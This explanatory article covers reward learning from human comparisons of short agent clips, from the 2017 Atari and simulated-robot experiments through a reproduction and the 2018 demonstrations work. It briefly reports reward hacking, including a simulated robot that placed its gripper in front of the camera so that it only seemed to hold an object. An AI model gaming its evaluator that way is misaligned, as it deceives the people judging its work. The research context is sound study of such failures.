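# Scaling reward learning from human comparisons of agent trajectory clips

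## Learning a goal from comparisons of short clips

Reward learning from human comparisons trains an artificial agent when nobody can write its goal as a formula. A person watches two short videos of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. From hundreds or thousands of these choices, a neural network learns to predict which behaviour the person would prefer. The agent then trains using those predictions as its score. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers have used it on video games, simulated bodies and robots.

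### Agents, rewards and the missing score

An agent is anything that makes decisions, such as a program playing a video game or the controller of a robot arm. At every step it receives an observation (a camera image, the last few frames of the game) and takes an action (a joystick move, a torque on a joint). Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one run of the policy.

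In the textbook setting, the environment also returns a number at each step, the reward, and the agent must find a policy that maximizes the total. Later rewards normally count slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The agent begins by acting roughly at random, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high totals more likely. When a win comes at the end of a long game, it is hard to tell which of the thousand earlier moves contributed to it, so training takes many repetitions, normally hundreds or thousands of hours of play.

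Games supply their own score. Most useful tasks do not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be some function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula and leaves the job undone. (A reward for having no crumbs in view pays just as well for throwing a cloth over them.)

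One way around this is to record a person doing the task and have the agent imitate the recording or infer the person's goal from it. But this requires someone who can do the task, and such a person is hard to find when the agent's body has many joints and doesn't resemble a human's. Judging an attempt takes less skill, as with a backflip, which nearly everyone can recognize though few people can do one.

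### The training loop

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method the form that later work has built on. Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The second process cuts short clips from the agent's trajectories, one to two seconds long in their work, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The third process fits the reward model, a network that predicts a reward for each step, to all the comparisons collected so far. The agent then learns from the updated predictions, so the next pairs show its new behaviour. Comparisons collected throughout training are called online feedback.

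People are asked to compare pairs of clips because, as Christiano and colleagues found, they compare far more consistently than they score. They are shown clips rather than single actions because a sequence of actions has an outcome they can judge. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that a trainer can hardly tell whether one action in one state is good when the agent has an unfamiliar body.

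The reward model makes this arrangement practical by reducing how much a person has to watch. If a person had to supply every reward by hand, a thousand hours of experience would take at least a thousand hours of watching. If the person instead answers 1,000 comparisons between pairs of 1.5-second clips, they watch 50 minutes of footage, less than 0.1% of the total, and the reward model supplies the rewards for the rest. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, put the share that a person has to review at around 0.1%. The method depends on generalisation, because nearly all the rewards the agent receives are guesses about moments that nobody has judged.

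Separating the reward model from the policy has other advantages. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this separation as splitting the "What?" from the "How?". The person only evaluates results, and the reinforcement learning algorithm discovers which actions produce them. When the agent misbehaves, researchers can ask whether the reward model is wrong or the policy has failed to follow a good one. They can also switch to a stronger learning algorithm without changing how people give feedback.

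### From choices to rewards

No one ever gives the reward model a reward to copy. The data consist only of choices, so the fitting needs an assumption that links the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The probability that the person prefers A is then

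P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and the odds grow exponentially with the gap between them. Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. (Later researchers have questioned whether people really choose between clips by summed reward.)

Suppose the predicted sums for clips A and B are 2.0 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.731.

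People sometimes press the wrong button or look away at the wrong moment, even on easy pairs. The formula alone doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, the predicted probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708, and no prediction can rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05.

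Fitting the model means lowering its cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. The loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the person picks A and −ln 0.292 = 1.23 if the person picks B. After a B answer, the training step lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B, so the model gives B a higher probability. A tie counts as half an answer each way, which pulls the two sums together. The random-answer correction matters most when the sums are far apart. With a gap of 10, one contrary answer would produce a loss of about 10 without the correction, enough for a single mistaken click to distort the model. With the correction, the loss is about 3.

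A person's choice between two clips does not show which steps led to it. But similar steps recur across many clips, some that people preferred and some that they rejected, and a network can fit all of these choices only by assigning reward to the steps that tend to determine which clip people prefer.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp R(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), which depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and a predicted reward of 0.3 means nothing on its own. Adding 5 to the reward at every step raises the totals of two 25-step clips by 125 each, which leaves the probability and the loss unchanged.

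The comparisons carry some information about the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the rewards in the example would raise the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881. But this information reflects how reliably the person chooses, not how much better one behaviour is. If the judge never errs, the bare formula does not determine a scale, because a wider gap always fits the answers slightly better. The scale does not affect which policy is best, because a policy that maximises a total also maximises twice that total. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them.

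The reward's zero point doesn't matter if every run lasts equally long. But if the agent can end a run early, for instance by falling over, adding a positive constant to the reward at each step encourages it to stay up, and adding a negative one encourages it to end the run. Christiano and colleagues removed such early endings from their test environments for the related reason that an ending by itself reveals something about the task.

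Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed such ambiguities in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two reward functions can produce identical preferences over trajectories, in which case no number of comparisons can distinguish them. This matters only if they lead to different best policies. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the best policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state. Roughly, the agent gains reward on entering a state and loses it again on leaving, so a detour gains it nothing in the long run. These results assume infinite data. With a few thousand comparisons, the reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has compared, which is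 the more serious worry in practice.

### Forerunners

None of the ingredients was new in 2017. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches the agent live and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a model of these signals and takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already allowed for long-term effects. People react late, so the algorithm for fast tasks spreads each key press over the actions of the preceding moments. Nine trainers taught agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. One automatic method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, though others cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

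TAMER learns only while somebody is giving feedback, and Knox and Stone left tasks whose results are delayed or out of the trainer's sight for future work. It was also limited to small sets of inputs until *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended it to images. With 15 minutes of feedback, the Deep TAMER agent played Atari Bowling better than humans did. Warnell and colleagues contrasted the few thousand steps of interaction it needed, on an ordinary laptop, with the roughly 10 million simulator steps that the clip method needed. The comparison is fair for skills an agent can learn in minutes, but nobody can give live feedback throughout a skill that takes thousands of hours of practice.

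*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) replaced ratings with preferences. The method was intended for swarms of small robots, whose designer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can neither write a reward nor give a demonstration. The robot performed a whole run, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. From the rankings, a program estimated the value of a run as a weighted sum of the time spent in each of a set of sensor and motor states. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing which run to show next. About 15 were enough on each of two toy problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting the drug dose for a simulated cancer patient. In both, a program stood in for the expert.

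Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, then added a model of the user's mistakes. They brought the small humanoid robot Nao to a target pose in 10 interactions on an easier version of the task and 24 on a harder one. In a grid world, simulated users made more mistakes when the program underestimated their competence, because it learned more slowly and kept showing them runs that were hard to tell apart.

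A weighted sum of a few features cannot express much about a screen full of pixels. Ranking whole runs is also slow, because a person must watch a complete run to make each judgment, which yields only one bit of information. Akrour and colleagues themselves observed that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, and that an expert may dislike a run because of one fragment of it.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced comparisons of short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their program ran two policies from the same starting state, for as few as 10 steps, and asked an expert which result looked more like the desired behaviour. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 selected queries were as effective as more than 500 random ones. But the "expert" was again a program, which answered according to the model being tested. The method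 needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, some prior knowledge of which starting states were useful, and hand-made features. It also defined "better" as closer to a hidden target policy, so a superior way of doing the task would have counted as an error.

Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips and the idea of optimising a learned estimate of what the judge wants. They dropped the hand-made features and the common starting state, and used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times the human effort.

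### Why it was expected to scale

A simulated agent can practise day and night for the price of the computing, so human attention is the scarce resource, and the reward model reduces how much of it training needs. Leike and colleagues proposed applying this approach much more widely. They argued that practically every economically valuable task people do on a computer can be treated as reinforcement learning, with observations as inputs and mouse or keyboard actions as outputs, but that the reward is missing. Their proposal to learn it assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The second assumption has clear exceptions. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, unless the answer comes with an explanation. Where the assumption holds, people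 could train agents to do things that people cannot do themselves.

Leike and colleagues cautioned that success was not guaranteed, and much of the experimental work since bears on three of their doubts. The first is whether the agent comes to exploit the reward model, finding behaviour that earns high predicted reward but fails the intended goal. They thought this problem, called reward hacking, was possibly the method's greatest weakness. The second is how many comparisons a task requires, and how fast that number grows as tasks become longer and more varied. The third is whether people can judge the clips. A second or two of a video game is easy to assess, but a capable general agent would act for hours, sometimes with more skill than the person watching. It is far from obvious that anyone could then say which of two clips is better.

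## The 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots

It is hard to test a method for teaching goals that nobody can write down, because nobody can measure how well the agent has done. Christiano and colleagues therefore began with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all standard reinforcement learning tests that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the agent, trained it on comparisons alone, and then used the reward to measure its performance. On each task, they compared agents trained on a person's answers with agents trained directly on the true reward. They also trained agents on answers from a synthetic oracle, a program that adds up the true reward in each clip and prefers the clip with the higher total. Finally, they taught agents three behaviours that had no existing reward.

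### How the system ran

The three processes of the training loop ran asynchronously, so the reward for the same behaviour could change while the agent was learning it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used A2C (a synchronous form of A3C) for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots, with settings that already worked for ordinary rewards. The only setting they changed was TRPO's bonus for varied actions, because TRPO can explore too little when the reward changes.

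The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The reward was the average of their outputs, after each had been normalised separately. For the robots, each network had two layers of 64 units. For the Atari games, each had four convolutional layers and took the last four frames of the screen as input, at 84 by 84 pixels. Even small networks can memorise a few hundred comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the data from each network. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

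Many pairs of clips would teach the model little, because it can already predict the judge's answer. To find more useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidates from the agent's latest behaviour for every pair they showed. Each network predicted which clip the judge would prefer, and the judge saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose three networks put the probability that the judge prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. At least one of them is badly wrong, and the judge's answer will help to correct it. If all three put the probability at 0.5, they rate the clips about equally good. The program then skips the pair because the predictions don't differ, even though the judge's answer is as uncertain as it can be. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have estimated how useful each answer would be to the agent.

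The judge answered questions fastest at the beginning. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy acting at random. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons did, and the reward model made 200 passes over them before the agent started to learn. Otherwise the agent might have learned a bad policy from an untrained reward model and never recovered. After that, the rate of questions in the Atari games fell roughly in proportion to 5/(5 + T), where T is the number of frames played, in millions. The rate halved by 5 million frames and fell to a tenth by 45 million. This schedule gave the agent a decent reward model early on and still left some questions for the new situations that a better player reaches. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old answers about clumsy play would not outweigh new ones.

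### Removing clues to the goal

Ending an episode early reveals part of the goal to the agent, so in the robot tasks Christiano and colleagues replaced early endings with a penalty in the hidden reward. The agent could learn about this penalty only through comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or finished a game, so it experienced one continuous game. The synthetic oracle counted the end of a game as a penalty, except in Pong.

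The Atari screen also leaked information about the reward, because it displays the score. A reward model could have learned to read the digits and reward any increase, without learning anything about the game. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They also removed the penalty for large torques from the standard robot rewards, because a person judging a video cannot see torques.

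### Eight simulated robots

Two of the robot tasks involve balancing a single or double pendulum. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. The other five are locomotion tasks for the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the Swimmer, the Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The true rewards are simple functions of positions, distances and velocities. Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks, but that they used neural networks so the same method could also handle goals with no simple formula.

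A person answered 700 comparisons per task, and the synthetic oracle, an error-free program, answered 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 answers, the agents performed on average nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and varied more between runs. Depending on the task, 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones.

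There is less evidence on human judges than on the oracle, because each human result comes from a single run while each synthetic result is an average of five. One of the paper's authors judged Reacher and Half-Cheetah because time was short. Contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm judged the other six tasks. One contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule, which made progress on Hopper irregular.

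With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising, because the oracle's answers come from that same reward and contain much less information. One reviewer, in the reports published by NIPS (2017), thought the synthetic agents should do strictly worse and was not satisfied by the paper's explanation. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it guided the agent towards the goal in smaller steps. A comparison doesn't show when in a clip the agent earned the reward, so the model also assigns some reward to whatever usually comes just before. The agent then gets credit earlier than it would from the true reward.

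This explanation has some informal support. Matthew Rahtz, who later reproduced part of the work independently, plotted the predicted rewards for Pong in the notes to the code repository *learning from human preferences*. A model trained on synthetic comparisons seems to give a small reward each time the agent hits the ball, although the game awards points only when a player misses. But the published paper also allows for more ordinary causes, such as a change in the relative scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions, and none of its experiments distinguishes these from shaping.

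### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks because the reward model had to learn the reward from raw pixels and the agent needed far more training. A person answered 5,500 comparisons per game, while the smallest synthetic runs used 3,300. The paper's text also lists 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic comparisons for Atari, but those are the counts from the robot experiment. Synthetic results are averages of three runs, and human results are again from single runs.

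*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later listed rounded scores for six of the games. The last column of the table gives Christiano and colleagues' comparison with training on the true reward.

| Game | Score, 3,300 synthetic comparisons | Score, 5,500 synthetic comparisons | Against training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
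| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | Never equal, but often passed the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both had difficulty |

A Pong game ends at 21 points, so a score of 20 is nearly perfect. The number of comparisons made no visible difference in Pong or BeamRider but a large difference in Q*bert. In Breakout, the agent scored about 50 when it had enough comparisons.

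On most games, the agent trained on human answers did about as well as one trained on the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse. Often it did about as well as one trained on 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this was partly because people made mistakes and contractors working on the same run sometimes disagreed. They also suggested that the contractors worked at an uneven pace, so many of their answers could come from a short stretch of training and cover only a narrow range of play.

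Later comparisons of people with oracles have had mixed results. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons per Atari game and trained agents only on recorded play. In Breakout, the agents scored 33.5 with crowd answers, 3.0 with synthetic answers and 79.9 with the true reward. In Boxing and Enduro, the crowd's advantage was only about two points, less than the spread between runs, so the evidence favoring people comes mainly from Breakout. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared a crowd with the usual kind of oracle on simulated standing, walking and running. The oracle was a good substitute for people only in some circumstances, but the resulting policies could perform about equally well even when the human and synthetic answers did not agree closely.

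### The failure on Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing the colour of each one it lands on and avoiding enemies. The agent scored about 13,000 with 5,500 synthetic comparisons, but never learned to beat the first level with the same number of human comparisons. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues list Q*bert and Breakout as games where the method "failed to work at all". That description fits the human run on Q*bert but overstates the failure on Breakout, where the paper reports substantial improvement, though less than from training on the true reward.

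The synthetic runs succeeded, so the reward model and the learning algorithm were both adequate for Q*bert. Either the human answers were the problem or the single human run was unlucky. Christiano and colleagues suspected the clips, because 1.7 seconds of Q*bert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. A later finding by Ibarz and colleagues fits this explanation. Over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human comparisons of Q*bert clips missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while a model trained on synthetic comparisons captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both models tracked the true score well.

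On most games, including Q*bert, their agents also learned about as well from people as from the oracle. Coarse human judgments of short clips can therefore be enough to teach Q*bert. But these agents also learned from recordings of an expert playing and used a different learning algorithm, so the result doesn't show which change solved the problem.

### Where people did better than the built-in reward

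Enduro is a racing game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent that steers at random rarely passes one, which gives A2C little to learn from, and answers from an oracle that follows the score did not help. Human judges tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another, even if it didn't get past. The agent could therefore learn from partial progress, and it outperformed agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Leike and colleagues described the result as superhuman.

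The comparison with A2C makes the human judges look somewhat better than they were. Christiano and colleagues noted that their result was about what DQN, another learning algorithm, achieves on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues then trained a DQN agent on synthetic comparisons alone, and it scored 1,400 with 3,400 comparisons and 1,600 with 6,800, whereas the 2017 agents trained on synthetic comparisons had scored zero. The synthetic answers therefore contained enough information to teach Enduro, but the 2017 learning algorithm could not find the right behaviour from them. People made up for this by judging near misses generously.

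On the Ant task, the agent trained on human feedback clearly beat the ones trained on synthetic answers. The researchers had told the contractors to look first for a robot that was standing upright, and only then for speed. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Part of the improvement came from the researchers' knowledge that an upright robot learns to walk more easily, but the method has the advantage that they could convey this knowledge in a sentence of plain English.

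In both cases people rewarded promising behavior as well as results. Another conference reviewer suspected that people generally do this, and that their preferences are closer to value, the total reward a situation can be expected to lead to, than to the reward collected within the clip. If so, human comparisons would often speed up learning, but they would also violate the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry fit. Unlike rewards from the potential shaping described earlier, rewards for progress don't cancel out over a detour, so an agent might learn to keep making progress without ever finishing. Ibarz and colleagues later found that some of the annotators' attempts to guide exploration left agents stuck in fruitless repetition.

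### Behaviours with no built-in reward

Christiano and colleagues then turned to goals that the environments did not reward at all, keeping the same settings and answering the comparisons themselves.

The best-known result is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The robot learned to consistently flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height and a few other quantities. It also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

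With 800 comparisons, again in under an hour, the Half-Cheetah learned to move forward while standing on one leg. The third behaviour was driving level with the other cars in Enduro instead of overtaking them. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each game. Changes in the background disrupted this behaviour, probably because the reward model had partly learned to associate certain scenery with the judge's approval.

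These three examples come closest to the method's real purpose, but the evidence for them is the weakest in the paper. There was no true reward to check against, so the authors, who had also judged the clips, counted a result as a success if they were satisfied with the videos. This hardly matters for a backflip, which is easy to recognise, but it does matter where appearances can mislead. For example, one of OpenAI's simulated robots learned to place its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

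### What happened when they removed parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. Each robot run used 700 synthetic answers, and each Atari run used 5,500. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agents performed poorly, and in Pong they sometimes rallied endlessly without scoring. The other tests examined how to choose pairs, how long clips should be and what to ask.

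Agents sometimes did better when pairs were picked at random instead of by disagreement between the networks. The runs with one network instead of three also used random pairs, since measuring disagreement requires more than one network. Any benefit from averaging three networks therefore has to be judged against the random-pair runs, not the full method. When Ibarz and colleagues built their own version, choosing pairs by disagreement did not improve on random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped the ensemble.

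Rahtz offered two guesses about why asking about the most uncertain cases might hurt. The rule may pick too many strange clips and leave too few questions about common situations, which make up most of the agent's experience. Or the idea may be sound, but three networks may be a poor measure of uncertainty.

It is still unclear whether asking about the most uncertain comparisons works better than choosing them at random, though recent results suggest the difference is small. Disagreement within an ensemble remains the most common uncertainty-based rule for choosing questions, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain over random pairs from using the most uncertain pairs in a pool ten times as large. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026)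 tested a similar kind of selection for language models and found that it struggled to outperform random choice.

Christiano and colleagues also found that clip length affected performance. When they cut the clips to a single time step on the robot tasks, performance fell so much that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They didn't run this test on the Atari games, where the reward model always reads several frames together. Longer clips taught the model more per comparison but less per frame. They chose clips of one to two seconds because of how long people took to judge them. People needed a moment to understand any clip, however short, so cutting clips below that length saved almost no time. Above it, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

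In the last test, the oracle gave the exact total of the true reward for each clip instead of comparing clips, and the model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the wide variation in the size of rewards on these tasks, which makes it harder to fit exact totals than to put clips in the right order. In the Atari games, they had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed this problem. The two kinds of feedback gave quite different results from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

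This test favoured scores because the oracle never makes a mistake. Christiano and colleagues noticed that people compare clips more consistently than they score them, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours, but this test can't measure that advantage of comparisons.

### An independent reproduction

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes Rahtz's attempt to rebuild the system from the published paper. With synthetic comparisons, one agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square and another learned to play Pong. With Rahtz's own comparisons, a third learned to stay alongside other cars in Enduro. A time limit kept the weather in the game from changing, which avoided the confusion over backgrounds.

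Training the Enduro agent took about two and a half hours on a desktop-sized machine. Rahtz spent the first hour answering 500 comparisons of random driving, the reward model trained on them for half an hour, and the agent learned for another hour while Rahtz kept answering. Human labelling was the bottleneck, and with saved answers the whole process took half an hour.

Much of the original method turned out to be unnecessary for these tasks. Rahtz used one network instead of three, chose clips at random because early tests suggested this was more likely to succeed, and requested comparisons at a constant rate. The reproduction also left out the adjustable penalty on large weights and the allowance for random answers.

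That loop was much harder to get working than it sounds. Rahtz planned for three months of spare-time work but needed about eight, and spent roughly $850 on computing. Every run failed for a couple of months because Rahtz had not normalised the images going into the reward model, even though the model's accuracy at predicting preferences had looked fine all along. Later, Rahtz fixed a mistake in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The fix completely broke the agent's training, again with no visible change in the reward model's accuracy.

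Both episodes suggest that a reward model can predict comparisons well and still be useless for training. A likely reason is that a comparison tests only the total rewards of two clips, while the agent learns from the reward at every step. Two models can agree on nearly all the totals but distribute the reward within each clip quite differently.

Rahtz also found that the settings for the moving dot, the simplest of the three tasks, succeeded in only one run out of three. Such instability was common in reinforcement learning at the time, so the human results from 2017 should be read with care. The result of a single run may reflect luck rather than how well people taught the game. Another small reimplementation, *DIY RLHF*, also did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. It taught an agent to balance a pole in under 30 minutes, including the labelling, but its agents for Pong and Donkey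 Kong learned some good habits and then stopped improving.

Rahtz also questioned whether the reward model generalises to new situations. By the end of the Enduro run, the comparisons covered almost every position the car could take on the track, so a network could do well there by remembering which positions the judge liked. Rahtz suggested testing this with a much simpler model that ranks the clips the judge has already seen and gives each new clip the reward of the most similar one.

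## The 2018 experiments combining demonstrations with comparisons

In the 2017 Atari runs, the first 500 comparisons were between clips of an agent pressing buttons at random. In Pong, random play gives a judge something to compare because the paddle sometimes hits the ball. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get past ladders, ropes and a monster before earning any points, and a random player almost never does.

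Ibarz and colleagues, working at DeepMind and OpenAI, saw two problems with learning from comparisons alone. First, an agent that explores at random reaches few different situations, so its clips look alike and even a well-informed judge can teach it little. Second, each answer gives only about one bit of information, which limits a person to a few hundred bits an hour.

Recordings of a person playing help train an agent because they show it places it would never reach by chance and contain about 15 decisions per second. But an agent that only imitates usually falls well short of the person. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to copy a human player on 42 Atari games, and the agents did worse than the player on every one. Ibarz and colleagues therefore used recordings to get the agent started and comparisons to improve it from there.

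### The protocol

An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or between 12 and 84 minutes of play. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings with DQfD, the algorithm that Hester and colleagues had developed. A DQfD agent estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. To imitate the expert, it has to rate the expert's action above all the others. The training therefore reduces the loss

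max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

where m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the agent values the expert's action at 2.0 and the best alternative at 1.5. The loss is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, and it reaches zero only when every alternative is at least 1 below the expert's action. Without this term, the estimates for actions that the expert never took would have no data behind them, and the agent might rate one of those highest.

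The imitating agent then played the game, and the program randomly drew 500 pairs of clips from its play for the judge to compare. As in 2017, each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. These comparisons were already more useful than in 2017 because the agent was no longer acting at random.

In some runs, the program also generated comparisons by matching each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the expert's recordings and marking the expert's clip as better. This tripled the initial data without adding work for the judge. The method relies on the assumption that the expert plays better than an agent that has only imitated the expert.

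After the reward model had been trained on all these comparisons, the agent trained on the recordings a second time. This second pass was needed because DQfD uses rewards as well as actions to make its value estimates consistent from one step to the next, and the untrained reward model had supplied only small random numbers during the first pass.

The main phase consisted of 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps while the reward model stayed fixed. The judge then compared random pairs of clips from the new play, and the reward model trained on the enlarged set of comparisons. Human judges answered about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. The agent kept the recordings in memory and trained on them throughout. It recalculated the rewards for old experience each time it reused that experience, so a correction to the reward model also changed what the agent learned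 from earlier play.

### Nine games and four labelling schedules

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are very hard to play well without demonstrations. Each run lasted 50 million agent steps.

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest at a falling rate. The reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. On each schedule, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on comparisons alone, on recordings plus comparisons, and on both plus automatic labels. A fourth group of agents only imitated the recordings.

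In most of the experiments, a synthetic oracle compared the clips, and those results are averages of three runs. Human contractors compared clips only in the runs that used demonstrations without automatic labels, and only on the two longest schedules.

The table compares the results on the full schedule. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings but trained their agents separately.

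| Game | Expert's average | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Recordings, comparisons and automatic labels | Recordings and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
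| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

### What each kind of feedback contributed

The paper gives two different counts of the games in which the combination beat imitation. The abstract says seven of the nine, while the results section says eight, all except Private Eye. The discussion gives the count as seven with about 1,000 comparisons. Most likely, the combination beat imitation in seven games on the shortest schedule and in an eighth with additional comparisons.

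Demonstrations mattered most in games where exploration is hard. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and in Hero they gained nothing from extra comparisons. Better feedback would hardly have helped, because the agents produced too little behavior worth judging. Even an agent that Hester and colleagues had trained on the true reward, without demonstrations, averaged only 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye.

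Demonstrations also helped in Q*bert, where an agent did better with them and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

One reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues wondered whether people's time would be better spent recording more demonstrations than answering comparisons. The paper didn't test this directly, but its result with half the demonstrations suggests that more from the same expert would have added little.

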